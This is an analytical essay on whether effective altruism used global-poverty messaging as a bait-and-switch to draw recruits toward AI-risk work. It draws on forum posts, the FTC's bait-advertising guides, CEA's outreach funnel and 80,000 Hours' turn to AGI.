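# The "bait-and-switch" charge against effective altruism: from bednets to AI risk

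## What the charge says and what would make it true

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023) recounts how it grew out of a few small organisations. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York to find the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. The same year Toby Ord, an Oxford philosophy student, announced Giving What We Can on a web forum for utilitarians, and in 2009 he relaunched it with William MacAskill. Members pledged at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations could best "fight poverty in developing countries". MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, a careers service, in 2011. In 2012 the Centre for Effective Altruism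 (CEA) took in Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours and gave the movement its name. Meanwhile GiveWell had begun a side project, with money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to look for riskier and less proven ways of doing good. The project became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder, which made AI safety a priority in 2016.

The standard example of effective giving is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets in sub-Saharan Africa. Each bednet cost about $2 in 2023, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, and GiveWell estimated that a $5,000 donation to another malaria charity could save a life.

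The reasoning that supports bednets can also support very different causes. Someone who thinks that a stranger's distance makes no moral difference may come to think the same of a stranger's date of birth, and the future could hold trillions of people. If it holds one trillion, and a million dollars of research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, the expected gain is 1,000 lives. The same money would save 200 lives through a malaria charity at $5,000 each. This is the usual argument for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and for work on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Longtermists rank AI and engineered pathogens highest among these risks. The weak point in the argument is the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody can measure the way researchers can count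 malaria deaths.

### Two explanations of one change

Critics of EA mostly agree that its public emphasis moved from nets to AI. They disagree about whether anyone had planned it.

On one account, the movement drifted from its original causes. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), wrote that EA "originally focused" on poverty in the global South and on factory farming, and called the turn to existential risk a "dramatic shift". In later remarks, Crary (2024) again said that the movement began with extreme poverty and animal suffering and then "lost this focus". Quillette lamented that an early humanism had given way to apocalyptic scenarios. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes longtermism moving from the fringes of the movement to the fore. Yet the same article traces EA's intellectual origins partly to Nick Bostrom's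 work on threats to humanity and the early AI research of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which makes it odd to say that the movement drifted into AI. Insiders also use the language of drift. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), described people who want EA to return to its "core, original, ideas", including global health.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, rejects the idea that EA drifted toward AI risk. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, published in April 2024, Weiss-Blatt argued that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members, using global poverty to attract them to a movement whose real purpose was AI risk. This is the strongest form of the charge, because it accuses particular people of intending to deceive. Weiss-Blatt bases it on old forum posts by EA figures and on Gleiberman's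 research. The article calls that research a dissertation, but it is a peer-reviewed discussion paper that Gleiberman wrote as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp.

Gleiberman's version is more careful. After years of reading EA forums and websites, Gleiberman concluded that EA had communicated on two levels from the beginning, with global poverty for the public and new recruits and AI and existential risk for the committed core. Phrases such as "doing good" served both audiences, a practice Gleiberman calls strategic ambiguity. The respectable poverty work then served as a "credibility bridge" that led some recruits to the other agenda. Like Weiss-Blatt, Gleiberman rejects the drift story, but grants that everyone working under the EA banner sincerely believes they are doing good. That concession doesn't rule out a bait-and-switch, because someone can sincerely think AI work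 is the best way to help humanity and still be insincere in asking the public to buy nets.

Both writers also say that all this happened "in plain sight". This weakens the claim of concealment, since anyone could read the forums. But someone who had learned about EA from a newspaper column would have had no reason to look for them.

Émile Torres makes a different complaint in Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022). Torres accepts that EA initially focused on global poverty and that members turned to the far future over time, but objects to how longtermists market longtermism. According to Torres, MacAskill chose a weak definition of the word because it would appeal to the public, though he thought a stronger one was probably right. His 2022 bestseller, *What We Owe the Future*, also leaves out the enormous populations of simulated "digital people" that figure in his academic work. MacAskill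 attributed the omission to lack of space, and Torres offers a less flattering explanation as a guess. The bait here is a mild longtermism and the switch is to a strong one, so the article lends little support to the claim about bednets, although people often cite Torres among the critics who make it. Torres's general view of EA has since hardened, and *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls it "a dangerous cult".

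A recent criticism similar to this charge shows how easily critics can mix the two explanations. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis faults other critics for taking the bednet pitch "at face value", which sounds like an allegation of a hidden plan. But Davis also says that EA's founding principles "have come to play third or fourth fiddle" to the comforts of a tech-industry subculture. This describes drift, because it implies that the principles once mattered more.

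The Trump administration's attacks on EA in autumn 2026 are separate from the bait-and-switch charge. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) describes officials who object to EA's views on AI and its influence in that field. They would presumably object just as much if the movement had never mentioned malaria.

Whether effective altruism drifted toward AI risk or followed a hidden plan depends largely on when its leaders came to put AI risk first and when they said so. If the movement drifted, its leaders believed the poverty message when they gave it, and later changed their minds and their public message at about the same time. If they had a plan, they knowingly put AI risk first in private before they did so in public. An early interest in AI risk does not settle the question, because people can care about two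 causes at once, or hold a view without planning to lead others to it. The answer may also differ between founders, since one may have put AI first from the start while another came to that view years later.

### What counts as bait-and-switch

The term comes from retail. The US Federal Trade Commission's Guides Against Bait Advertising, *16 CFR Part 238*, define bait advertising as "an alluring but insincere offer to sell a product or service" that the advertiser does not really want to sell. The purpose is to switch the customer to something else, usually at a higher price or on terms that suit the seller better. eCFR's *Title 16*, part of the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, still listed the guides in June 2026. They deal with commerce, so applying them to a social movement is an analogy, but some of the detail carries over well.

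Under the Guides, a seller who uses deception to make first contact with a buyer has broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Disparaging the advertised product is evidence of a scheme, and so is a pay plan that discourages staff from selling it. Real sales of the advertised product don't clear the seller because, according to a closing note, they are sometimes a "mere incidental byproduct" of the scheme and lend it "an aura of legitimacy".

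For EA, the full charge needs four premises:

1. The poverty offer was insincere: the people who made it did not really want the public to take it up.
2. Those people withheld their real aim, which was work on AI and the far future.
3. They then moved recruits or money to that aim.
4. The recruits and donors would not have come had they known.

The legal test requires less than this list. A shop can meet it by baiting customers, even if it switches none of them and none would have stayed away had they known its intent. But critics of EA allege more than an attempt, and the harm they describe depends on the later premises. The last premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns what people would have done with information they lacked.

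Insincerity also has to mean more than preferring something else. A salesman who hopes customers will choose the more expensive model, but happily sells them the cheap one, is not baiting them. Similarly, an EA organiser who ranks AI above malaria but is glad of every net is making a sincere offer. The offer is insincere if the organiser regards net donors as useful only if they later convert.

Mission drift, a real change of aims over time, does not meet the test of insincerity because the aims changed after the offer. But it can turn into bait if an organisation keeps handing out its old leaflets after its aims have changed, because it is then making an offer it no longer means, even if it was sincere when it printed them.

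Staged persuasion means starting with claims that a listener will readily accept and working up to harder ones, as most teachers do. CEA's "funnel" is a staged model of outreach in which a wide audience narrows to a committed core. The model is as consistent with honest persuasion as with dishonest persuasion, though Weiss-Blatt treats it as part of the scheme. Staged persuasion is honest if the speaker believes the opening claims and is open about where the argument is heading.

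Strategic ambiguity is harder to classify. Someone who says "we help people do the most good", meaning AI but knowing that the audience will picture bednets, hasn't lied or explicitly offered bednets. But the Guides also forbid statements that create a false impression and so make a later switch possible, and a speaker who counts on being misunderstood comes close to making one. This case meets the premise about withholding, but whether the offer was insincere depends on how one interprets the offer.

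EA's defenders can reasonably answer that the movement offered a method, with bednets as an illustration, and that it always professed cause neutrality, a willingness to support any cause according to how much good it does. On that reading, a recruit who ends up in AI safety got what the movement promised. This answer is weaker where the offer was specific. Giving What We Can's original pledge named poverty in developing countries, so a person who signed it was not committing to an open-ended search for the best cause.

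The charge is also hard to apply because a shop has an owner, whose intentions decide whether an advertisement is bait, while EA has no leader or spokesperson, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. Gleiberman thinks that picture is naive, because CEA runs the main forum and the conferences and a small circle sets priorities. If Gleiberman is right, critics can identify a seller. Otherwise they have to make their case speaker by speaker, and the results will differ. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing on famine inspired the movement, defends EA in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) by pointing to the lives that donors save through charities GiveWell has assessed. He is also a critic of longtermism, so this can hardly be bait coming from him, though the same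 words could be bait from someone who privately thought malaria a distraction. The withholding premise also doesn't plausibly apply to everyone at every date. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP in November 2026 that AI safety "gets the most emphasis right now", while denying that EA and AI safety are the same thing.

### Three invented cases

The premises come apart more clearly in simple cases than in the history of a movement.

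| Premise | Donor whose gift buys nets | Student pressed toward an AI career | Member who changes after open argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere offer | Depends on who asked | Depends on the organiser | No |
| Real aim withheld | Depends on who asked | Depends on the publicity | No |
| People or money moved | No | Only if the pressure works | Yes |
| Would not have come | Unlikely | Depends on the student | No |

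Suppose a donor reads a column about malaria and gives $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which spends it on nets. Even if the columnist cared only about AI and kept quiet about it, the donor is not a victim of a switch, because the donor wanted nets and the money bought them. But the gift might lend respectability to a scheme aimed at somebody else, a possibility the Guides' closing note leaves open. This is close to what Gleiberman means by a credibility bridge.

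Suppose a student joins a university course on giving, and from the middle of term the organiser presses the whole group toward careers in AI safety. The pressure is at least an attempt at a switch, and if the organiser also belittles charity work, it resembles the disparagement that the Guides describe. Whether the other premises hold depends on further facts. If the poster listed AI among the topics, the organiser withheld nothing. If the organiser would have been happy to see the student become a regular donor to health charities, the offer was sincere. And a student who was curious about everything might have joined even a course advertised as being about AI. But if the poster mentioned only charity, the organiser wanted only AI recruits, and the student took an AI job but would never have signed up for a course about AI, then all four premises hold and "bait-and-switch" is the right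 name for it.

The last case is a member who has given to health charities for ten years, reads the case for AI risk and the best objections to it, argues it through with friends who disagree, and then moves the donations to AI. Money has gone from global health to AI, but none of the charge's other premises is met. A survey would record both this member and the deceived student as people who arrived caring about poverty and now favour AI. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know what each heard before joining.

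## Was the poverty message sincere? What leaders wrote

Much of the evidence against EA's leaders comes from one researcher, Gleiberman, reading old web pages. Gleiberman followed EA's public forums and blogs for four years without taking part, and saved more than 12,000 texts. The published analysis uses 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and AI), and 106 from Felicifia (the utilitarian forum where Ord announced Giving What We Can). Gleiberman interviewed nobody, reasoning that CEA coaches members on how to talk to outsiders and that members would be more candid among themselves.

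Reading old posts, as Gleiberman did, is a good way to find out what EA members told one another. Readers can check the quotations through the links in the paper, and people writing in 2011 could not have known what critics would ask in 2022. But this method can't show how common a view was, because Gleiberman gave priority to posts by prominent members and posts about outreach, where people would discuss how to present the movement, and did not count how many posts advised discretion and how many opposed it.

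Differences between "public-facing" and "core" texts are also hard to interpret. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of CEA, talked to journalists in 2010 and 2011 about giving to the distant poor while he was writing about existential risk as a philosophy student. Gleiberman treats this as an example of EA's two levels of communication. But someone who cared about both causes and discussed each with the audience interested in it would have left the same record.

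Omissions from quotations also matter. In 2014 Peter Wildeford, later a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, published notes of a conversation about marketing with Michael Bitton, an EA communications specialist. Gleiberman's excerpt contains a warning that newcomers might accept the global poverty angle but recoil from topics such as cryonics and AI, followed by a statement that EA wants "people that are more EA". Gleiberman left out a sentence between the two, printed by Techdirt, in which Bitton was unsure whether this was meant as a reason to play down the stranger topics. That sentence shows that Bitton, at least, had not settled this question of strategy.

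Weiss-Blatt's own summary is even looser. She writes that Yudkowsky acknowledged that "sending money to Africa" was never the "actual plot", joining phrases from two comments written two years apart. She also quotes MacAskill as saying that existential risk mitigation "dwarfed" poverty relief. His full sentence, which appears earlier in the same article, includes the condition that you take the arguments about existential risk seriously.

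### What insiders wrote

The MacAskill statement that critics quote most comes from a Felicifia thread about donating to CEA. On 4 June 2012, four months after co-founding CEA, he wrote there that new members tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Gleiberman says MacAskill wrote this approvingly, which seems fair, but MacAskill was describing a pattern and did not propose using poverty to lead people to existential risk.

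In November he came closer to treating the pattern as a selling point. A LessWrong reader who thought existential risk research was the best use of money worried that gifts to MacAskill's organisations would mostly pay for poverty relief. MacAskill answered that 34% of the 80,000 Hours members surveyed meant to give to existential risk, and that he expected a dollar given to 80,000 Hours to be worth more than a dollar to that cause alone. The sample was only 26 people. In this exchange, a founder was courting donors concerned about AI with the prospect of winning converts to their cause. He did so in public, under a post that named existential risk as one of the causes 80,000 Hours served and reported that 61% of the same members planned to give to global poverty.

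The most damaging advice in the record came from "utilitymonster", a pseudonymous user of the Felicifia forum, on 22 June 2011. The user claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, and Gleiberman accepts the claim because Ord, MacAskill and others who posted on the forum never disputed it. A high-school student had remarked that High Impact Careers, soon to become 80,000 Hours, only ever talked about lives saved. Utilitymonster replied that this was exactly right and said the group should talk about lives saved in public, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and direct resources to x-risk later if an excellent opportunity came up.

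A thread from the following June, *Why people give to developing-world charities* (Pat 2012), suggests that utilitymonster did not think the nets were merely bait. Pat asked why so many effective altruists supported poverty charities when animals and future people were so much more numerous, and saw some truth in the explanation that they did so for public image. Utilitymonster, who now declared an affiliation with CEA, defended nets and deworming on their merits, as a very cheap way of making people healthier and more productive, with economic benefits that would compound over a very long time. Utilitymonster leaned toward existential risk but was uncertain, and admitted to having trouble telling a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. A person who argues for nets at this length among fellow insiders probably values them for their own sake, so the 2011 comment is better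 evidence of withholding than of insincerity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote on LessWrong in 2013 that he regarded the rest of EA as "important only insofar as they raise visibility" and eventually bring people into "the actual plot". In 2015, commenting on a post by Robert Wiblin, a former executive director of CEA, he argued that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. He thought that only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good, and that putting AI in front was "shooting yourself in the foot".

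In his 2013 remark, Yudkowsky values poverty work only for the recruits it brings, which fits the definition of an insincere offer almost exactly. But he did not found GiveWell, Giving What We Can or CEA, and there is little sign that he was asking the public to buy nets. He hoped his own cause would benefit from an offer other people were making. A critic who uses the remark against those people has to show that they shared his hope.

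Scott Alexander, author of the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, wrote in a 2012 article for 80,000 Hours that spending $800 on a laptop meant the death of an African child whom the money could have saved. In 2015, describing himself as a proponent of AI risk charities, he wrote that supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". He was responding to people who wanted EA to distance itself from AI altogether in case it put recruits off, and he presented discretion as something even his side accepted. He was plainly advising supporters to say less in public about AI risk, though he gave that advice on a public blog. Nothing in the 2015 quotation suggests that he thought the child's life unimportant.

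Not everyone who worked on AI risk agreed with this advice. Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, wrote in 2016 that he was not sure bednets should be the public face of effective altruism. He suggested talking more about subjects between bednets and AI, such as biosecurity and economic policy.

Jonas Vollmer helped to lead Raising for Effective Giving, a group that collected donations for several charities. In a 2018 Facebook discussion of a new EA handbook, he said that the group put long-term causes first but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Gleiberman reads this as a candid admission of double messaging. But the group also raised money for AI work. *My Cause Selection*, a comparison of charities that Dickens published as a donor, describes it as directing donations to MIRI and Animal Charity Evaluators, among others. If the group passed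 gifts for poverty on to poverty charities, the donors got what they paid for. It would be closer to a bait-and-switch if the group approached poverty donors in order to turn them into AI donors, but Vollmer did not say that it did.

Some members objected at the time. The blogger Ozy Brennan argued in 2017 that effective altruists should name the cause they thought best, and complained that much introductory material used poverty examples even when its authors were "people I know perfectly fucking well only donate to MIRI". That year an anonymous former employee of an EA organisation reported hearing people say, with a wink, that poverty was "just what we do to get people in the door". Jan Kulveit, who later led a rationality summer school for teenagers, recalled in 2018 that he had joined two years earlier and found that the core of the movement put the far future first. He agreed with the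 reasoning but was uneasy that the public material did not match it, and he compared the situation, "with some exaggeration", to a conspiracy or a church.

These complaints are better evidence for the charge than Yudkowsky's remarks, because they concern people who were making the poverty pitch. Brennan claimed to know the authors' giving habits, and the former employee had heard the joke in person. But neither named anyone, so readers can't tell how many people they meant. And an author who gives only to MIRI may still want readers to buy nets, particularly readers who would never give to MIRI.

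### The funnel

CEA published its funnel model in 2018 and defined the levels on a companion page:

1. The audience is the part of the general public with an interest in EA's mainstream ideas.
2. Followers have had limited contact with EA and understand its basic principles.
3. Participants use EA research to decide where to give, and often take the Giving What We Can pledge.
4. Contributors help the movement grow, for example by running a local group or posting on the forum.
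5. The core have an expert understanding of EA's ideas and usually act on them through their careers.
6. Leaders run the major organisations or develop the ideas.

People can stop at any level or leave, which CEA calls "leakage". In 2018 it said it was focusing mostly on turning contributors into core members, because it believed many of them could work full-time on the world's most pressing problems. Weiss-Blatt adds a line that gives priority to getting a few people "all the way through the funnel" and dates it to 2018, but Gleiberman cites it to a 2019 page about running local groups.

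In these definitions the levels measure knowledge and commitment. Gleiberman's diagram adds causes to them, with poverty at the wide end and AI at the narrow end. There was some basis for this. The team behind the movement's 2017 survey used the same picture, and wrote that poverty was the most relatable cause for newcomers and that AI became more appealing with exposure. But they were explaining a pattern in survey answers. Gleiberman goes further and claims that CEA's early publicity, including MacAskill's column for the news site Quartz and his book *Doing Good Better*, was meant to build a broad base of poverty-minded supporters from which to recruit. The paper quotes no document from those years in which CEA states this aim, and a model published in 2018 is weak evidence of what CEA intended in 2013.

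By 2017 CEA staff were complaining about the poverty-only image. Kerry Vaughan, who worked on community building there, wrote that mass media stripped EA's ideas of nuance, leaving people thinking EA meant earning money and giving it to GiveWell charities. Vaughan recommended reaching fewer people, in conversation. Gleiberman's explanation is that the broad message had drawn in recruits who did not take to the core ideas. That may be right, but CEA was then trying to correct the misunderstanding that the alleged bait-and-switch relied on.

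### What was already public

Outside the forums, 80,000 Hours was writing about existential risk on its website by May 2012. Gleiberman's own bibliography lists an 80,000 Hours page, archived on 1 May 2012, about the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom studied existential risk. It also lists an 80,000 Hours interview, archived the next day, about existential risk research at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. CEA was then less than three months old, and less than a year had passed since utilitymonster advised 80,000 Hours to keep existential risk for "hardcore members".

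Its other causes also went beyond poverty. In MHR's *New interview with Will MacAskill*, the interviewer remarks that the first archived version of the 80,000 Hours site already listed farmed animal welfare. The last chapter of Singer's 2015 book about EA for general readers covers Bostrom's argument and MIRI's case for safe AI, although he treated them as the far edge of a philosophical discussion. In 2016, the year Open Philanthropy took up AI safety, 80,000 Hours ranked AI first on its list of the world's most pressing problems.

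This evidence makes it hard to argue that leaders outright concealed their interest in existential risk after 2016, and doubtful that they concealed it before then from anyone who visited the 80,000 Hours website. But until the mid-2010s, newspaper readers and television viewers heard almost entirely about poverty, often from people who were also interested in existential risk.

### Two founders who changed their minds

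Holden Karnofsky's history is hard to reconcile with a plan that the founders shared from the beginning. In 2012, as co-head of GiveWell, he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, explaining why he would not recommend donating to it. Four years later he made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy and published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, one of which was the risk from advanced AI. Gleiberman cites the post only as evidence of Open Philanthropy's commitment to AI and does not discuss the change of mind. Karnofsky may have taken AI risk fairly seriously all along, since he could criticise the organisation without rejecting its cause. But someone secretly building support for AI work would have had little reason to discourage donations to the best-known charity doing it.

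A remark by Karnofsky does give Gleiberman's charge some support. At a GiveWell board meeting in January 2013, Karnofsky said he had "really never believed" that evidence was the only path to doing the most good. This is awkward for GiveWell, which had built its name on proven charities, because it suggests that its public method was narrower than its co-founder's private view. But the remark does not suggest that he preferred AI, and GiveWell itself published the record of the meeting.

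MacAskill's account of his conversion is less convincing. He wrote in the New York Times in 2022, while promoting *What We Owe the Future*, that it "took me a long time to come around to longtermism" and that the idea of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold. In the book, he said he had tried to make the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. Gleiberman doubts this account because MacAskill already listed existential risk among the causes when he discussed his organisations online in 2010 and 2012. MacAskill's close colleagues were also immersed in the subject. Ord was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute when he conceived Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo.

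MacAskill's own donations are better evidence of his views than the causes he listed or the views of his colleagues. In *Where I'm giving and why*, posted on 30 December 2013, MacAskill (2013) wrote that about half of his donations that year went to outside organisations, including the Against Malaria Foundation and three other health charities. He explained that he made these gifts to demonstrate his support for highly cost-effective charities, partly because his donations represented CEA. But he expected CEA itself, a new effective altruism fund, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge to do more good per dollar.

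So MacAskill ranked an existential risk centre above bednets less than two years after the date when, by his later account, he still needed convincing. "A long time" might cover the years from 2009, when he helped relaunch Giving What We Can, to 2013. The phrase fits less well with the impression his publicity gave, that he worked on poverty for most of a decade before changing his mind. He published *Doing Good Better* and most of his poverty articles for Quartz after that ranking.

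The ranking doesn't make those writings bait. MacAskill gave money to the health charities and called them highly cost-effective, and he preferred to give his own donation to CEA, which promoted poverty work along with its other causes. He also published all of his reasoning under his own name. He was probably sincere in wanting people to buy nets, but he thought other options were better and mentioned them much more readily to EA readers than to the general public.

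### A plan, or advice?

Bait-and-switch was the movement's plan only if the people who controlled its outreach agreed to use poverty to recruit people for the AI cause. Utilitymonster's comment is the closest evidence of such an agreement, but it is one leader's opinion in a conversation with a teenager. The later advice suggests there was no agreed policy. Yudkowsky opened his 2015 comment with "As I've said repeatedly", and people do not usually have to keep urging a strategy their colleagues have already adopted. Alexander was answering effective altruists who wanted to drop AI from EA's public image, and Bensinger was disagreeing with his own institute's co-founder.

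The record does show that several influential people advised discretion between 2011 and 2015, explicitly for the sake of image, and that some writers and speakers practised it. Those writers and speakers may have needed no instruction, since nets are easier to explain in a newspaper column than AI risk. "From day one" is Weiss-Blatt's inference, and Karnofsky's public opposition to the Singularity Institute counts heavily against it.

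Insiders could nonetheless see that the poverty message had created an obligation. Oliver Habryka, who helped to manage an EA fund for long-term causes, wrote in 2021 that his main reason for not turning EA entirely over to longtermism was that this would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. He was talking about keeping a promise, though Gleiberman paraphrases this as a wish to preserve the public's perception of the movement. There would have been no promise to keep if the public had understood from the start that the nets were only an example.

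## What newcomers are told in courses and career advice

By 2016, 80,000 Hours publicly ranked AI first on its website. But many people first meet EA at a university stall, in a discussion course or through a careers adviser, and whether the movement withholds its priorities depends on what they are told. Since at least 2018, organisers have argued about whether introductions to EA push AI too hard or hide how much it matters.

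### The 2018 handbook

On 2 May 2018 CEA released a second edition of its Effective Altruism Handbook, a collection of essays and talks. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, Dalton (2018) hoped it would become a reference point for newcomers and that local groups would share it with their members. Readers soon objected to its balance of causes. One calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages about causes. Only 16% of respondents to the movement's own survey had named AI as their top cause. Another reader noticed that the articles on animals and global poverty each spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose that cause.

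A defender of the handbook counted staff instead. Of the staff at 17 organisations that had recently posted updates in the EA newsletter, about two-thirds worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% at those focused on poverty and 12% at those focused on animals. The defender thought the most involved people leaned toward the far future because they had "better access to the balance of reason". Another commenter replied that this count left out anyone fighting poverty at Oxfam or in a government department. The two sides disagreed about whether an introduction should represent the people who identify with EA or those who work at EA organisations, and a newcomer would have learned most from seeing both figures.

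Dalton apologised and said CEA had not meant to present AI as the only thing worth working on. He said it had included several articles on AI because people misunderstand AI risk more easily than global health. He adjusted the contents that month and planned a larger revision, which CEA put off after a change of leadership. A year later a forum post, *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook*, renewed the complaint, and CEA's content specialist conceded that the handbook "isn't an ideal resource".

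The handbook devotes nearly half its pages on causes to AI, so it is poor evidence of concealment. Dalton's advice on how to use it supports the critics more. When a reader asked whether to recommend the handbook or MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, he suggested MacAskill's book as an introduction to the principles. He said the handbook was for people who had already shown some interest, and that it better reflected CEA's view of which causes to put first. Another commenter described *Doing Good Better* as much more focused on global poverty. A beginner who followed Dalton's advice would read the more poverty-focused book first and the AI-heavy one later. This staged persuasion is honest if whoever recommends the first book is open about what is in the second.

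By 2019 EA Hub, a website with resources for local groups, carried advice for organisers under the heading "Preventing 'Bait and Switch'". So organisers had recognised the problem about five years before Techdirt accused the movement of it. The advice suggests that the movement had no policy of baiting newcomers, but also that some newcomers had probably felt baited. CEA later moved EA Hub's material for organisers to a separate website, condensing and updating some of it, according to *Launching the EA Groups Resource Centre*.

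### Career coaching

*Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), a collection of criticisms of 80,000 Hours published by the careers service itself, included the complaint that it should do more for people who did not put the long-term future first. Two months later, Todd's *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)* (2020) explained how narrow the service had become. At least half its effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter one of its "priority paths", which did not include careers in global health or farm animal welfare. It planned no new detailed articles on either subject, though about a fifth of its effort still went to a wider range of problems. Yet by then 80,000 Hours had become the most common way people found out about EA.

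A former organiser of local groups replied with disappointment, describing career coaching that had seemed to have a hidden agenda. The organiser thought 80,000 Hours could set aside its own ranking when giving advice, as civil servants set aside their political opinions when advising ministers.

Todd sympathised with people who had experienced a "bait and switch", and admitted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes portrayed itself as a more general source of advice than it was. But he disagreed that it should become more impartial. If staff promoted causes they ranked low, he argued, readers would reasonably misjudge what the staff valued, and this "creates the bait and switch dynamic in the first place". He preferred to state the ranking openly and leave advice on careers in fighting poverty to advisers who prioritised it.

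Todd's answer is reasonable. A civil servant's job is to serve the minister's aims, whereas 80,000 Hours had its own aim of doing as much good as possible. Clients are better off knowing what it thinks that involves, but they need to know before the appointment. Another commenter pointed out that the website's front page still didn't mention longtermism, probably the commitment newcomers were most likely to dispute.

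### Courses and broadcasts in 2022

The introductory fellowship is a discussion course, usually run by a student group. In 2022 a critic of longtermism's influence counted five sections on causes in the standard eight-week syllabus, three of them about longtermism. The critic found no arguments against longtermism, even in a week on what the movement might be missing. Dalton, who by then ran CEA, replied that it was updating the course and asked for the best critiques to include.

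A student who finished that course would have known that EA cared about the far future, so the complaint is that the course was slanted, not that it concealed anything. But some students will have signed up after seeing a poster that described it only as a course about doing good, and learned what it covered only by attending.

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Theo Hawking described a friend at another university whose fellowship began with the basic arguments and an invitation to criticise them. When he did, the organisers thanked him but had no satisfying answer, and they built the following sessions on the claims he had questioned. One reader commented that this was bad practice even for people whose only aim was to recruit AI safety researchers, because the field needs students who can find holes in an argument on first hearing. The anecdote is second-hand. The post drew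 132 comments, according to the EA Forum's page on *Effective altruism groups*.

Broadcasts disclosed less than the courses did. In late 2022 a participant in the movement complained that Todd had appeared on a BBC programme about the best job for doing good without mentioning AI, which 80,000 Hours had ranked first for six years. The same person recalled a 2014 flyer that seemed to offer advice to artists but led to an 80,000 Hours event where an art dealer urged the audience to give away their income. The participant conceded that nobody had said anything false, but objected to being "misled by omission". A guest can't choose every question, but one asked about the best job has an obvious opportunity to name the one he would recommend.

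### What organisers were rewarded for

CEA also paid some organisers of local groups through its Community Building Grants. At the end of the first year, it judged the programme's success mainly by how many group members had applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached the interview stage. CEA based its list of qualifying roles on 80,000 Hours' priority paths but made it somewhat broader.

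The person who managed these grants from 2018 to 2021 now considers the approach a mistake. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), the former manager writes that CEA judged groups mainly by case studies of members who had landed promising jobs. This gave organisers, many of whom also gave members one-to-one career advice, a strong incentive to push members toward careers that CEA would recognise as valuable. The former manager would be wary of sending students to a university careers counsellor whose own job depended on which careers the students chose.

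These grants are uncomfortably close to the kind of pay plan that the Federal Trade Commission's Guides count as evidence of bait advertising. An organiser who had recruited a student with talk of malaria could expect more credit if the student took an AI policy internship than if they took a job at a malaria charity. CEA may not have intended this, and the former manager finds it hard to say what effect it had. Dalton said in a 2022 comment that CEA no longer used the first-year criteria, but he later marked the comment as one he no longer endorsed.

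### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organization's older articles would stay online, but those on other subjects might become less prominent. 80,000 Hours would do "little to no" research on careers unrelated to AI, and such jobs would have to meet a higher standard to appear on its job board.

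80,000 Hours said in its announcement that its values had not changed, since it already ranked AI first and was still trying to do the most good. Even if both claims are true, the change creates a practical problem for people who recommend the service. 80,000 Hours had spent more than a decade building a reputation for advice on many causes, and organisers were still sending people there because of that reputation. In the forum discussion, one reader urged it to keep the old name for the broad service and launch the AI work under a new one. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that its existing site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was.

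80,000 Hours kept its name, which preserved its audience but warned newcomers less clearly than a new name would have. It also went ahead with a commercial edition of its general career guide, partly because the book would extend its reach and encourage a way of thinking about careers that was "helpful for our new, more narrow goals". A general book that brings readers to an AI-focused organisation resembles the credibility bridge Gleiberman described, except that 80,000 Hours announced the purpose in advance and said that the guide explains its views on AI.

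That leaves organisers to pass the information on. When one asked what to do about fellowship members, Jess Binksmith, chief of staff of 80,000 Hours, suggested giving them a choice of several career services and adding more caveats when recommending 80,000 Hours' material. This takes almost no effort and would prevent most of newcomers' surprise.

### The student from Bath

Later in 2025 an organiser of the EA group in Bath described what happens when nobody passes the information on. One of the group's members, who was interested in conservation and plant biology, had gone to an EA student summit in London where about half the organisations worked on AI. She came back surprised and wondered whether the movement had much to offer her.

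Her surprise made the organiser think about the group's stall at the university, where the organiser would instinctively mention climate change and pandemics to passing students before AI. The inequality in funding never came up in conversations about how to choose between causes. The organiser did not blame the summit, whose hosts had invited a range of groups, but found the same imbalance at the main London conference. Survey results also showed that the most engaged members were much more likely to favour longtermist causes, and newcomers were not told about any of this.

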